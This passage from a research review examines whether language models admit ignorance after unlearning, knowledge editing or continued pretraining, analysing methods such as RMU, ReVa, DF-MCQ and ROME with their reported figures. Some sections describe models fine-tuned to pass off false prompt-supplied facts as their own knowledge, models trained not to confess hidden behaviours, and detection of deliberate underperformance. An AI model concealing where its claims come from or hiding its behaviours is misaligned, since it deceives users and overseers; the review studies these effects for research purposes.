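Here $h_t(x)$ is the activation at token $t$ of a text with $n$ tokens, and $c$ is a constant. Later layers then get almost the same meaningless input regardless of the text. The loss doesn't specify what the model should reply.

Gradient ascent runs normal training backwards and pushes down the probability $p$ of the right answer. Normal training lowers $-\log p$, while gradient ascent raises it, and it has no upper limit as $p$ approaches zero. The model can therefore keep improving its score by wrecking its predictions. A popular variant, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares the model's probability for the answer, $\pi$, with that of a frozen copy, $\pi_0$, and minimises

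$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

Gu and colleagues argue that NPO inherits the unlimited growth of gradient ascent, but their own formula doesn't support this. The loss falls to zero as $\pi$ shrinks, and the pressure to shrink it further fades. The NPO models they tested were still badly damaged, so the damage needs another explanation.

### Forgetting without admitting it

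Most of their results come from Zephyr, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, and WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions that stand in for knowledge useful for making biological weapons. They put about 1,200 of these questions to the model without the options, both with and without an instruction to refuse if it was unsure. The rejection rate, $R$, is the share of questions on which the model declined or expressed uncertainty. After each rejection, they asked "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and allowed only yes or no. The stability, $S$, is the share of rejections that the model stood by. The product

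$$R_2=R\times S$$

is the share of all questions that it declined both times.

| Model | Declined at first | Stability | Declined both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr | 1.85% | 83% | 1.53% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 14% | 0.19% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.41% | 41% | 26.17% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 75% | 45.42% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 76% | 6.64% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 98% | 63.00% |

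BLUR is a refinement of RMU, and ReVa is the method that Gu and colleagues propose.

RMU removed knowledge without making the model more likely to admit that the knowledge was missing. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller whose maker withdrew it because of heart risks, the RMU model invented a description. The rejection rate fell from 1.85% to 1.36%, a difference of about six questions, which is too small to be meaningful. A keyword program counted the rejections. When the researchers checked it against GPT-4.1-mini, it had wrongly counted 2.3% of the other replies as rejections, so both rates could be largely counting errors.

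But Zephyr also declined fewer than 2% of the questions before the unlearning, when it got 64.7% of the four-option questions right. If it knew a share $k$ of the answers and guessed the rest, then $k+(1-k)/4=0.647$, so $k$ is about 0.53 and it lacked nearly half of the answers. The RMU result therefore shows that removing knowledge doesn't create a habit of abstaining, but it can't show whether a model that already abstained when it lacked an answer would also abstain on questions about the removed knowledge.

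Adding "I don't know" training raised the rejection rate to 63.41%, but the model abandoned most of these rejections when asked if it was sure. Gu and colleagues conclude that the rejections are superficial. The drop may have another cause, because one of the stock responses in the training data was "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", which is a safety refusal rather than an admission of missing knowledge. The keyword program counts both as rejections. A model that declined because a topic is dangerous could reasonably answer "no" when asked if it was sure that it didn't know.

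Refusal training without RMU first left the knowledge in place. On a second model, with 8 billion parameters, it raised the rejection rate from 5.92% to 15.01%, but accuracy on the four-option questions only fell from 71.09% to 70.70%, so missing knowledge can't explain the extra refusals.

### An "I don't know" that meant "the last option"

Gradient ascent seemed to do much better on multiple-choice questions. The researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, and the 8-billion-parameter model chose it 71.01% of the time after NPO. When they kept the option in the same place but replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California," the model chose it 71.12% of the time.

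A further test on Zephyr shuffled all five options. The NPO model now chose "I don't know" on 19.24% of questions and the irrelevant sentence on 17.65%, both close to the 20% expected from random guessing. Before the shuffle, it had apparently been choosing the last position or avoiding the first four. NPO had also badly damaged the model's general knowledge, cutting its correct answers on a general-knowledge test from 1,591 to 53.

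In the same shuffled test, the original Zephyr chose "I don't know" 9.87% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 3.69%, a difference of about six percentage points. After RMU, it chose them 18.32% and 15.51% of the time, a difference of under three points. Removing the knowledge made the model guess more evenly among the options, and if anything the meaning of "I don't know" mattered less to its choice.

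### What ReVa teaches

ReVa starts from a model that RMU has already altered. The researchers wrote 20 questions that this model could not answer, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has in his brain. They added a long, emphatic instruction to admit uncertainty, recorded the model's activations just before each reply, and averaged them into a vector $r$. They then trained the model with the RMU loss again, using $r$ in place of the random vector $u$. After this training, text about the forgotten topic pushes the model's activations towards those that preceded its "I don't know" replies.

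The resulting refusals held up better than those from "I don't know" training. The model also didn't refuse everything, since it still answered 1,592 general-knowledge questions correctly. That check is too broad to show whether the model began to decline harmless biology questions. When Vasisht and colleagues trained models to refuse by topic, the refusals spread to neighbouring topics.

ReVa's loss does not depend on what the model knows, although Gu and colleagues say that ReVa encourages a model to "acknowledge what they no longer know". The loss applies the same push to every token of every text about the topic, including any facts that were not removed. In principle, ReVa could teach a model to refuse biology questions in the same way that a few dozen examples taught one to refuse questions about rivers.

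One of their experiments seems to count against this reading. When they applied ReVa to the original Zephyr, which still had the knowledge, the model declined only 2.43% of the questions. If refusals depended on the topic alone, they should have appeared there too. But Zephyr's accuracy on the four-option questions stayed at 64.7%, so the training may have failed to shift its activations much. In the model with the knowledge removed, RMU had already pushed the activations for texts on the topic towards a single vector, which probably made them easier to redirect together. A better test would apply ReVa to some of the removed topics and then ask about removed topics left out of that training. A model that had learned to recognise its gaps would decline those questions as well.

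The multiple-choice results are harder to reconcile with the model knowing that its knowledge is missing. After ReVa, Zephyr got about 31% of the four-option questions right, so it must have lacked most of the answers, yet it chose "I don't know" on only 7.18% of questions, compared with 8.79% after RMU alone. A second table puts the ReVa figure at 3.18%, next to 3.50% for the irrelevant sentence. The model's refusal on open questions doesn't seem to carry over when it only has to pick a letter.

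The effect also weakens with repeated questioning. In a longer test with paraphrased follow-up questions, the rejection rate fell from 63.98% in the first round to 51.52%, 41.20%, 31.78% and 25.49% in the next four. The rate dropped by about a fifth each round, although rephrasing a question adds no information about the answer. These results come from one dataset and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and ReVa may behave differently on larger models or other subjects.

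### Erasing a person

The method in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) produced far more abstention without training on any refusals. The paper distinguishes removing a fact from hiding it among false ones. Its criterion is entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible answers. A version of R-Tuning also used entropy. After real unlearning, the entropy should match that of a model trained without the fact. Hiding a fact only moves probability to a few decoys, so the entropy stays too low and the right answer may reappear when a question rules the decoys out.

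They removed ten people from Llama 3.1 8B, two at a time. One method, WHP+, hides facts by training the model on passages about other people with the target's name swapped in. Their own method, DF-MCQ, generates 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each person and trains the model to give every option the same probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(c\mid x_i)\,\big\|\,\text{uniform}\big].$$

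$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities for the options $c$ are from being equal. A second term keeps its answers about 100 celebrities from changing.

They then tested each model with open questions, yes-or-no questions and five-option questions:

| Model | Open questions declined | "Yes" when the proposed answer is true | "Yes" when it is false | Five-option accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
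| Original | 0% | 100% | 48% | 74.3% |
| WHP+ | 9.2% | 100% | 100% | 36.7% |
| DF-MCQ | 92.7% | 78% | 66% | 18.9% |

After WHP+, the model mostly gave invented facts in place of the real ones. It said the Florentine writer Benedetto Varchi was born in New York, and it answered "yes" to any proposed fact about the people it was supposed to have forgotten. Given a list of options, it still chose the right one nearly twice as often as chance. After NPO, the model never declined to answer.

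A model trained with DF-MCQ gave something close to an honest answer: "I couldn't find any information on a person named Wilhelm Wattenbach." Qwen2.5-7B also refused after this training, declining 88.2% of the questions. This is some of the best evidence that removing knowledge can be enough to trigger an abstention that a model has already learned to produce. But it is weaker than the figures make it look. Although the model produced the wording itself, Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until it said that it had no information, so they were selecting the training runs in which that wording appeared.

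Their argument that real unlearning should lead to abstention also assumes that the model declines whenever it lacks an answer. But Llama 3.1 8B rarely admitted ignorance in English in Aijaz and colleagues' test, so DF-MCQ must have done something other than return it to ordinary ignorance. The entropies also suggest this. On the five-option questions, DF-MCQ reached the maximum possible entropy, 1.61, whereas a model that had never read about Wilhelm Wattenbach would probably still favour a German birthplace because of his name.

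A likely explanation is that hundreds of flattened questions made the whole name unfamiliar. Lindsey and colleagues found that an unfamiliar name leaves Claude's default refusal switched on, and something similar may happen in Llama. The reply fits this explanation because it is about the person, not the particular fact in the question. The explanation would also help explain why RMU had no such effect, since questions about a field of biology don't depend on one erased name. But the two experiments used different models as well as different subjects, and Zephyr hardly ever abstained. Running DF-MCQ on Zephyr, or RMU on Wattenbach, would help separate these explanations.

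### Removing some facts and keeping others

If abstention depends on the name, the hardest case is a person about whom the model has lost some facts and kept others. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) created models with this kind of partial knowledge in *Confess What You Know*, which studies what happens when a deletion request doesn't match what a model knows. They taught Llama 2 7B ten facts about each of 20 invented authors, along with many facts about other authors, and then used gradient ascent to remove five of the ten.

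The average probability the model gave to the removed answers fell from 0.995 to 0.312. For the other five facts about the same authors it fell to 0.624, hardly lower than for facts about unrelated authors (0.658), so removing some facts about an author did little extra harm to the rest. These models would be well suited to testing whether a model can abstain on only the facts it has lost, because the author's name is equally familiar in every question. Kim and colleagues measured how much of each answer survived but didn't test abstention.

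They also found that a developer can do harm by removing facts that a model never had. When the request included five such facts per author, the probability of correct answers about unrelated authors fell to 0.412. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the forget set changes the loss on the retain set by roughly

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\approx\eta\,\langle g_{\text{forget}},\,g_{\text{retain}}\rangle,$$

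where each $g$ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the loss on that set fastest. For a fact the model has learned, this direction is fairly specific. For one it never learned, there is nothing specific to erase, and the direction overlaps much more with the one that damages everything else. A developer therefore needs to find the knowledge boundary before changing it.

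CONFS, a method that relies on questioning the model itself, prompts it to list everything it remembers about a person, follows up on details, and turns the claims into questions. The model then answers each question five times, and CONFS drops any question whose answers contradict the original claim too often. In a test on 20 invented authors, the final list covered 37.8% of the facts the model had learned, and 43.0% of its entries matched a learned fact, up from 22.7% before the consistency check. The scoring is strict, since a fact that CONFS splits into two questions earns no credit, but a model's own account of what it knows seems to be a poor guide without the repeated questioning.

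Kim and colleagues print the replies that several unlearned models gave to one question about an invented author's gender identity. The model they call the gold standard had unlearned exactly the facts it was taught. It neither gave the answer nor abstained, and instead repeated that the author's name was "not commonly used in many cultures". The model unlearned with the CONFS list replied that the matter was not clear, which is nearer to an abstention. A single question can't rank the methods, but this one illustrates that a model can fail to give a sensible reply even when the facts to remove were specified perfectly.

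### Teaching the removal and the admission separately

If removing knowledge doesn't reliably make a model admit that it doesn't know, a developer can train for both the removal and the admission. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, using models that take both images and text. They first taught the models about invented people, each with a face and a biography, and then tried to remove what the models had learned about 5% of them.

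Their method, FASD, has three parts. The first lowers the probability of the words that make up the answer, such as the person's name, and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. The second trains the model to refuse. The model writes a reply to a question about a forgotten person, and a frozen copy, instructed to say that the information is unavailable, supplies the probabilities the model should have given each next word. The frozen copy still has the knowledge and might finish a half-written name, so the researchers first delete the answer's words from its probabilities. The third part trains the model to keep answering questions about everyone else.

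They measured the effect of each part on Qwen3-VL-8B by leaving that part out. GPT-4o-mini assigned the refusal score, which rates how well Qwen acknowledged that the information was unavailable.

| Version | Four-option accuracy, forgotten people | The same, with refusal ruled out | Refusal score (out of 5) | Retained questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.0% | 15.8% | 4.42 | 1.2% |
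| Without suppressing the answer | 42.5% | 50.0% | 4.10 | 0.5% |
| Without teaching the refusal | 53.3% | 58.3% | 1.09 | 0% |
| Without retained questions | 3.3% | 8.3% | 5.00 | 100% |

The version without suppression declined politely but still picked the right answer half the time when it had to choose, so its refusals were hiding knowledge. The version without refusal training also kept most of its knowledge. Its accuracy was 58.3% when it couldn't refuse, compared with 61.7% before any unlearning, so an honest model should have answered. Chen and colleagues instead read this version as the opposite case, a model that has lost the knowledge but doesn't say so. Suppression and refusal training each removed little knowledge alone but a great deal together, which suggests that the two parts are less separate than the paper's title implies.

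The full method's 15.8% is below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that avoids the right answer still carries information about it, so the researchers checked whether someone could exploit this. Always choosing the option at one fixed place in the model's ranking gave at best 30.0% accuracy, which is within the range of chance, and changing the order of the options gave 27.7%. The model seems to have no useful preference left on those questions.

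The model had a refusal score of 4.42 and declined only 1.2% of retained questions, so it distinguished well between invented people of the same kind. But it could have done this by memorising which people to refuse, since the training told it directly, rather than by detecting that knowledge was missing.

The paper's test results give some reason to think that the refusals depend on the particular pictures or kinds of question in the training set. The paper scores open answers by their word overlap with the correct one, from 0 to 1, so a model that always declines should score close to 0. On the forget set, Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 0.597 to 0.000 and Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.613 to 0.080. On separate test questions that also measure forgetting, the 4B model rose slightly, from 0.319 to 0.348, and the 8B model fell only from 0.354 to 0.329. The refusals did survive paraphrases of the forget-set questions,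 so they don't depend on exact wording.

### Models that never learned a domain

Developers can avoid doubt about whether any knowledge is left by filtering a subject out of the data before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this for biology research that could help with weapons. The researchers then trained the finished model on 98,764 multiple-choice questions from other subjects, to make sure that its low scores on WMDP-Bio didn't just reflect a lack of practice with the format. It still scored well below an unfiltered model, and they attribute the gap to "genuine ignorance". Putting Gu and colleagues' open questions to this model would show whether it answers more honestly about a subject it never learned than Zephyr did after unlearning.

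Historical models, which are trained on old texts, allow a similar test for knowledge from after a certain date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a set of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and asks such models "Do you know about the following event" for each one. The question is meant to check that no modern knowledge has leaked in, but a "no" for an event from 1969 would also correctly report a gap in the model's knowledge. A "yes" would be harder to interpret, because the question already describes the event and models can lean towards agreeing, as Gemma did when asked about unfamiliar names.

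In the most informative experiment on filtered models, Rathi and Radford trained small models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, on web text with medical content filtered out. Some models never saw documents that a classifier had marked as medical. For others, the researchers filtered individual tokens, either replacing each medical token with a blank marker or leaving it visible but excluding it from the training loss.

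The largest filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions. After ordinary chat training, their replies to health questions were often irrelevant or repetitive, and sometimes fluent but false, such as a claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. The replies didn't admit ignorance. Yet a probe could distinguish medical tokens from others in these models almost as well as in an unfiltered one.

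Rathi and Radford then trained every model to refuse health questions and answer general ones. This comes close to the missing experiment on swapped labels, because all the models learned from the same refusals but only the unfiltered one had learned any medicine properly. If refusal training connects an existing signal to a refusal, models that lack the knowledge should learn to refuse health questions more easily. As predicted, the model that had seen blanks in place of medical tokens refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the general ones. The model trained without medical documents did badly, refusing general questions almost as often as health questions.

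The researchers suggest that the successful model had learned to separate tokens it had trained on from tokens it hadn't. Another probe supports this. The filtered models were poor at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease, as though they grouped all medical text together as unfamiliar.

The model that saw medical tokens without learning to predict them refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model, even though it had also missed its medical training. Refusal is probably easier to learn when a model has never seen the words, since lacking the knowledge was evidently not enough. Unfamiliar words would help a model recognize a question full of strange terms, but not a missing fact about a familiar person.

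## Whether a model can tell that a fact has been replaced

A missing fact about a familiar person is hard for a model to notice even when it has no answer. If someone has replaced the fact, the model also has a wrong answer to give. It may complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" as fluently as it once did with "radium", and her name is still familiar. Unfamiliar names and answers that vary between attempts are signs that a model has little information about a question, so there is little reason to expect them to reveal a replacement.

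### How an edit works

Knowledge editing treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the subject is Marie Curie, the relation is discovery, and the object changes from radium to krypton. A locate-and-edit method finds the part of the network that seems to hold the fact and changes its weights. The best-known one, ROME, changes one weight matrix $W$ in a feed-forward layer, a component that processes each token's activation separately. ROME assumes that the layer works like a lookup table, where the input $k$ at the last token of "Marie Curie" identifies her and the output $Wk$ carries facts about her.

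ROME records $k$ and searches for an output $v$ that makes the model continue the sentence with "krypton". It then adds a correction to the matrix:

$$W'=W+(v-Wk)\,a^{\top},\qquad a^{\top}k=1 .$$

Multiplying by $k$ gives $W'k=v$, so the matrix now returns the new output for Marie Curie. ROME chooses $a$ so that the correction is small for other subjects. ROME does not update related facts, such as the name of the Radium Institute in Paris, to match.

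### Too much confidence

In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a classifier can distinguish edited facts from those a model learned in pretraining. For each test, they edited 1,000 facts in one of two older models, GPT-J or GPT2-XL, one at a time or all at once depending on the editing method. They kept only the edits that still worked when they reworded the prompt. For each fact, they gave the classifier the last-layer activation at the end of the prompt and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. They trained it on only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

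The table gives F1 scores for GPT-J on two collections of facts, zsRE and CounterFact. Guessing scores about 50. For the last two columns, the researchers trained the classifier on the other collection and tested it on a version of GPT-J with further instruction training.

| Editing method | zsRE | CounterFact | zsRE, unseen | CounterFact, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 82.7 | 89.6 |
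| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 73.4 | 76.8 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | not tested | not tested |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 63.7 | 25.9 |

MEMIT is a relative of ROME that edits many facts at once. MEND and MALMEN use a second network to predict the weight changes, and they leave weaker traces. A single weighted sum of the activation's numbers largely separated edited from unedited facts after ROME, and to a lesser extent after MEMIT, but not after MEND or MALMEN. MEND did raise the output probabilities for edited facts, but it also raised them for unedited ones.

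A control on the unedited GPT-J scored 48.0 and 46.2, so the classifier wasn't just learning which facts the researchers had picked. But the classifier would be hard to use on a real model. For ROME on CounterFact, its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of unedited facts. If one fact in a thousand had been edited, only about 1% of the flagged facts would be real edits.

Much of the trace that editing leaves seems to be excess confidence. Holmov and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL assigned the original answers an average probability of 4.5%, and the new answers 87% after editing with ROME. Their figures for Llama 3.2 stay below 0.1% even after editing, so those figures probably don't measure the answers that model would give.

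High confidence in a replaced fact doesn't help a model decide to abstain. R-Tuning's entropy rule and semantic entropy both treat consistent answers as reliable, so both would probably miss "krypton".

### What remains of the old answer

A model might notice that a fact has been replaced if it still had the old answer and could compare it with the new one. To test whether the old answer survives, Holmov and colleagues trained a single mask to work for 3,000 different edits. The mask is a grid of ones and zeros that keeps some weights in the edited matrix and switches off the rest. They trained it to make the old answer more probable than the new one while switching off few weights.

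On 1,700 other edits made with ROME, the mask restored the preference for the old answer in 82% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 79% for Llama 3.2 and 68% for Qwen2.5. Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer at most 1.7% of the time. The edits appear to produce a strong signal that later attention layers pick up and that overrides the old answer. The mask removed this signal. When the mask was kept active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

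They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress knowledge instead of overwriting it. This is plausible and partly expected, because ROME changes only one layer. But the mask results may overstate how much specific knowledge survives. The test facts came from the same ten relations as the training facts, which had only 236 different old answers between them, so the mask could have partly learned to favour common answers.

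Prompts can also bring back the old answer without any change to the weights. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) report that facts edited with ROME reverted in 38% to 62% of cases under three kinds of adversarial prompt.

The new answer can also be recovered from the edited weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave a model five meaningless tokens as input, swapped in one edited matrix after another, and trained some of the model's other weights to output each edit's new object. For kinds of fact not in the training set, the model output the right object 85% to nearly 100% of the time. Removing the edited matrix's largest components also restored the original output for 94% of edits in GPT2-XL, but only 63% in Qwen2.5.

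### Edits made through the prompt

Someone who controls the hidden part of a prompt can replace a fact without changing the model's weights, by adding the false claim and some worked examples before the user's question. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) detected such edits using only the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens, with F1 scores of 83 to 86. In GPT-J, more than 60% of the original answers were still among those ten tokens. They also trained special tokens that make a model ignore the text before them, which often recovered more than 80% of the original answers.

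The unedited prompts contained only the question, so the classifier may detect any prompt that supplies an answer, true or false.

This kind of replacement should be the easiest for a model to report, because the new claim is in the text it is reading. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts inside a labelled tag in Qwen3-8B's system prompt (*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*). When the original model went along with a false fact, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from.

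To remove this habit, they fine-tuned Qwen on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag, and then rewarded it for using a fact without naming the source. The trained model often presented new false facts as its own knowledge and invented supporting details. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model was harder to train this way. After the document training, it acted on about 90% of the facts when answering simple questions, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt.

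### Reading a trace and reporting it

The classifiers and masks show that an edit leaves traces in a model's weights, activations or output probabilities. But researchers built these tools using labelled examples of edits, which the edited model doesn't have, and the results don't show that its own answers depend on these traces. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It can recover secrets that the other model learned in fine-tuning and won't reveal, but the report still comes from the model trained to read the activations, not from the one being examined.

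A model recognises an edit only if its statement that a fact has changed depends on the trace. There is little direct evidence about whether this happens. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) provides related evidence by asking edited models whether statements are true or false. It argues that models can pass the usual tests through shortcuts, without a real change in knowledge. A model that answers "krypton" when asked what Marie Curie discovered, but rejects the statement "Marie Curie discovered krypton", might seem to have noticed the edit when the edit just doesn't affect its answers to true-or-false questions.

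### False beliefs from synthetic documents

The closest thing to a direct test replaced facts in a different way. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treat a false claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared the resulting models with models given the claim in a prompt and models edited with AlphaEdit, a recent locate-and-edit method.

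They then told the models, "You were just finetuned on something false," and asked them what they actually believed. The models trained on documents gave the false answer only slightly less often than before. Beliefs implanted through a prompt weakened much more. When asked to find the error in a text containing the false claim, the models trained on documents usually missed it, except when the claim was very implausible. In Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

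In this experiment, the models were told that something was false, but were never asked whether a particular fact had changed. If a model returned to the right answer, that would also be hard to interpret. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. It could have recognised the error from its knowledge of physics, without being able to tell what the training had changed.

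The evidence inside a model that a fact has been replaced depends on how plausible the replacement is. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate implanted false facts from true statements, some of which had been implanted in the same way. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed every false event dated after the model's cutoff and three of the five dated shortly before it. The most plausible replacements may leave no simple trace for a model to use.

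Implanted events also replaced some honest abstentions. When asked about events after its cutoff, the original model declined to answer about 50% of the time, saying that the events were too recent. The fine-tuned models did so only about 20% of the time.

Sutradhar and Roger looked for a more specific internal signal that a statement is false. They translated activations in Qwen3-8B's middle layers into the words they point towards, and counted how many of the top ten meant something like "false" or "wrong". The average count was 0.534 just after a false fact in the prompt, compared with 0.007 after a true one. Models fine-tuned on documents about one false fact averaged 0.324 for other false facts but 0.006 for the one they had been trained on. By this measure, the implanted fact looked like a true one in the model that had learned it. However, a fixed list of words could miss other signs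 that the model represents the fact as false.

The fine-tuning also affected how the models handled unfamiliar names. When asked whether invented things such as "the Ondari River" were real, the original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%. Across 25 models, each trained on a single false fact, the average was 34.3%. Their answers about real things barely changed. Replacing one fact this way may make a model less able to recognise other gaps in its knowledge.

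### Training a model to describe what changed

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to report what fine-tuning had added. They trained thousands of copies of a small model, each on 100 stories based on one invented headline, but never included the headline itself in the stories. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make any copy state its headline when asked.

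A judge scored answers from 100 new copies on a five-point scale. Copies without the adapter averaged 1.00 when asked for the headline. With the adapter, Qwen3-4B averaged 4.22 and Gemma 3 4B averaged 4.56. Fine-tuning had therefore left information in the models that they didn't describe by default but could learn to describe.

An adapter trained to report hidden topics scored only 1.25 and 1.08 on the headlines. Every copy had a headline to report, so the test doesn't show whether the adapter could recognise that nothing had changed. The stories were also new information that didn't replace anything the model knew.

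In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a larger model and more varied training. They tested their adapter on 56 models with hidden behaviours, some of which came from synthetic documents. The models' developers had also trained them not to confess these behaviours. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

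False reports remain a problem. When the researchers applied a version of the adapter to two models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of the responses reported this kind of behaviour, but so did 15.8% of responses from comparable models that don't underperform. The adapters report general behaviours, such as always choosing the cheapest house, whereas a single replaced fact may leave much less to detect.

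### The missing experiment

A direct test could use two copies of a model and a set of facts that both can state. Researchers would replace a random half of the facts in one copy and the other half in the second, then ask each copy, about every fact, whether its answer had changed since pretraining. The useful measure, like sensitivity to gaps, is a copy's rate of "yes" answers about replaced facts minus its rate about untouched ones. The subtraction matters because, as *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) notes, models lean towards "yes" when asked whether they have detected tampering.

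The copies could still do well by noticing that krypton is an implausible answer, so some edits should replace an outdated answer with a correct one, such as changing Germany's chancellor from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. An unedited third copy should also judge the same answers. If it flags "krypton" as often as the edited copy does, the edited copy is only checking facts. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) similarly found that models were no better at spotting changes to their own written reasoning than to another model's.

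A second stage would train the copies to report some of the changes, then edit new facts with a different method and ask again. This stage would probably be harder to pass than the first, because Goel and colleagues' adapters transferred badly from one kind of change to another.

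## What happens to the boundary when a model keeps learning

An edit usually changes a few facts. Continued pretraining, which trains an existing model further on new text, can move the knowledge boundary across many subjects at once. It also lets researchers run the unlearning test in reverse, with the model gaining the answer to a question instead of losing it.

Suppose a model doesn't know where a minor architect died, and researchers train it to reply "I don't know" when asked. They then train it on ordinary articles that mention his death in Ghent, without showing it the question again. The model should now answer "Ghent" if it had refused because it lacked the fact, but should still say "I don't know" if it had memorised the refusal.

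A lifted refusal would prove little by itself, because further training can weaken refusals of every kind. The researchers would also need questions that had the same refusal training but whose answers never appear in the articles. The useful measure is then

$$P(\text{abstain}\mid\text{answer not taught})-P(\text{abstain}\mid\text{answer taught}).$$

A model whose abstention tracks its knowledge would score high. Memorised refusals and a general loss of refusals would both give a score near zero, but the model would abstain often on both sets in the first case and rarely on either in the second. The researchers would have to check that the model learned the answers, since a model that failed to learn them should keep abstaining. They could perhaps use multiple-choice questions that don't allow a refusal.

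No published experiment seems to run this test cleanly, but a few come close enough to be informative.

### Refusals that disappear together

In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) invented events for 2030 to 2035, including typhoons, elections and a football World Cup. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote 90 news-style articles containing 150 of the invented facts, and the researchers trained the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to predict the articles' text. Before this training, the model declined 82.86% of a set of unanswerable questions about other future events or about details that no article gave. Afterwards, it correctly answered 70.54% of the questions about the taught events but declined only 1.43% of the unanswerable ones. Judging by the percentages, the unanswerable set probably had only 70 questions, but a drop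 from 58 refusals to one is too large to be chance.

The model stopped refusing even when it had not learned the answer. It would have kept refusing if it had memorised its refusals, and it would have stopped only for the taught events if its refusals had tracked what it knew.

The model also abstained often when it was taught the facts in other ways. With ordinary fine-tuning, it had probably not learned the facts, so it was right to abstain and was not just repeating a memorised refusal. Zheng and colleagues examined this baseline and found that most of the correct answers had become no more probable.

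Their full method adds preference training on pairs that favour answers about the taught events and abstention on unknown ones. It brought abstention back to 82.86%, and the model answered 85.55% of the questions about taught events correctly. But the result depended heavily on the training schedule. The model declined 2.86% of the unanswerable questions when the researchers alternated between these pairs and general preference data at every step, and 82.86% when they alternated in longer stretches. The questions were equally unanswerable for both models, so the difference can't come from what the models knew.

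Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, found the same collapse with different data. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on three datasets: PISTOL and TOFU, which contain invented facts, and news from the first half of 2025. They then asked it unverifiable questions unrelated to the new facts, and people judged whether its responses expressed ignorance. The table shows how often they did.

| Training method | After PISTOL | After TOFU | After 2025 news |
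|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Mixing in other data | 80.6% | 48.7% | 65.4% |
| SEAT | 95.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

One question asks whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. The answer is Pope Francis's. The original model replied that it wasn't aware of any such announcement, while one fine-tuned version answered "Ringo Starr's".

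SEAT, their own method, freezes 80% of the weights, chosen at random. It also makes a copy of each training example with a made-up name in place of the real subject, and penalises the model for treating that copy differently from before:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}+\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_{\text{original}}(y\mid\tilde x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{new}}(y\mid\tilde x)\big].$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the example with the made-up name, $y$ is the reply, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. Shen and colleagues first checked that the model abstained on invented facts like those in PISTOL and TOFU. After training on PISTOL with this penalty, it reproduced almost all of the PISTOL answers and still abstained on 94% of TOFU questions.

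That is the pattern we would expect if abstention depended on what the model knows, but the training produced much of it directly. The model practised giving the PISTOL answers, and the penalty discouraged it from changing its behaviour towards unfamiliar names. Freezing the weights without the penalty is a fairer test, and the model still abstained on 80.6% of the unverifiable questions. However, some of those questions contain clues such as the word "imaginary", so this figure may overstate how well the model recognises what it doesn't know.

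*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) may be closest in design to the missing experiment. It studies models during continued pretraining and uses "knowledge contrast sets" to isolate how much their confidence depends on what they know. But it evaluates confidence, and a model could become more confident while still refusing questions it was trained to refuse.

### Why new facts encourage invention

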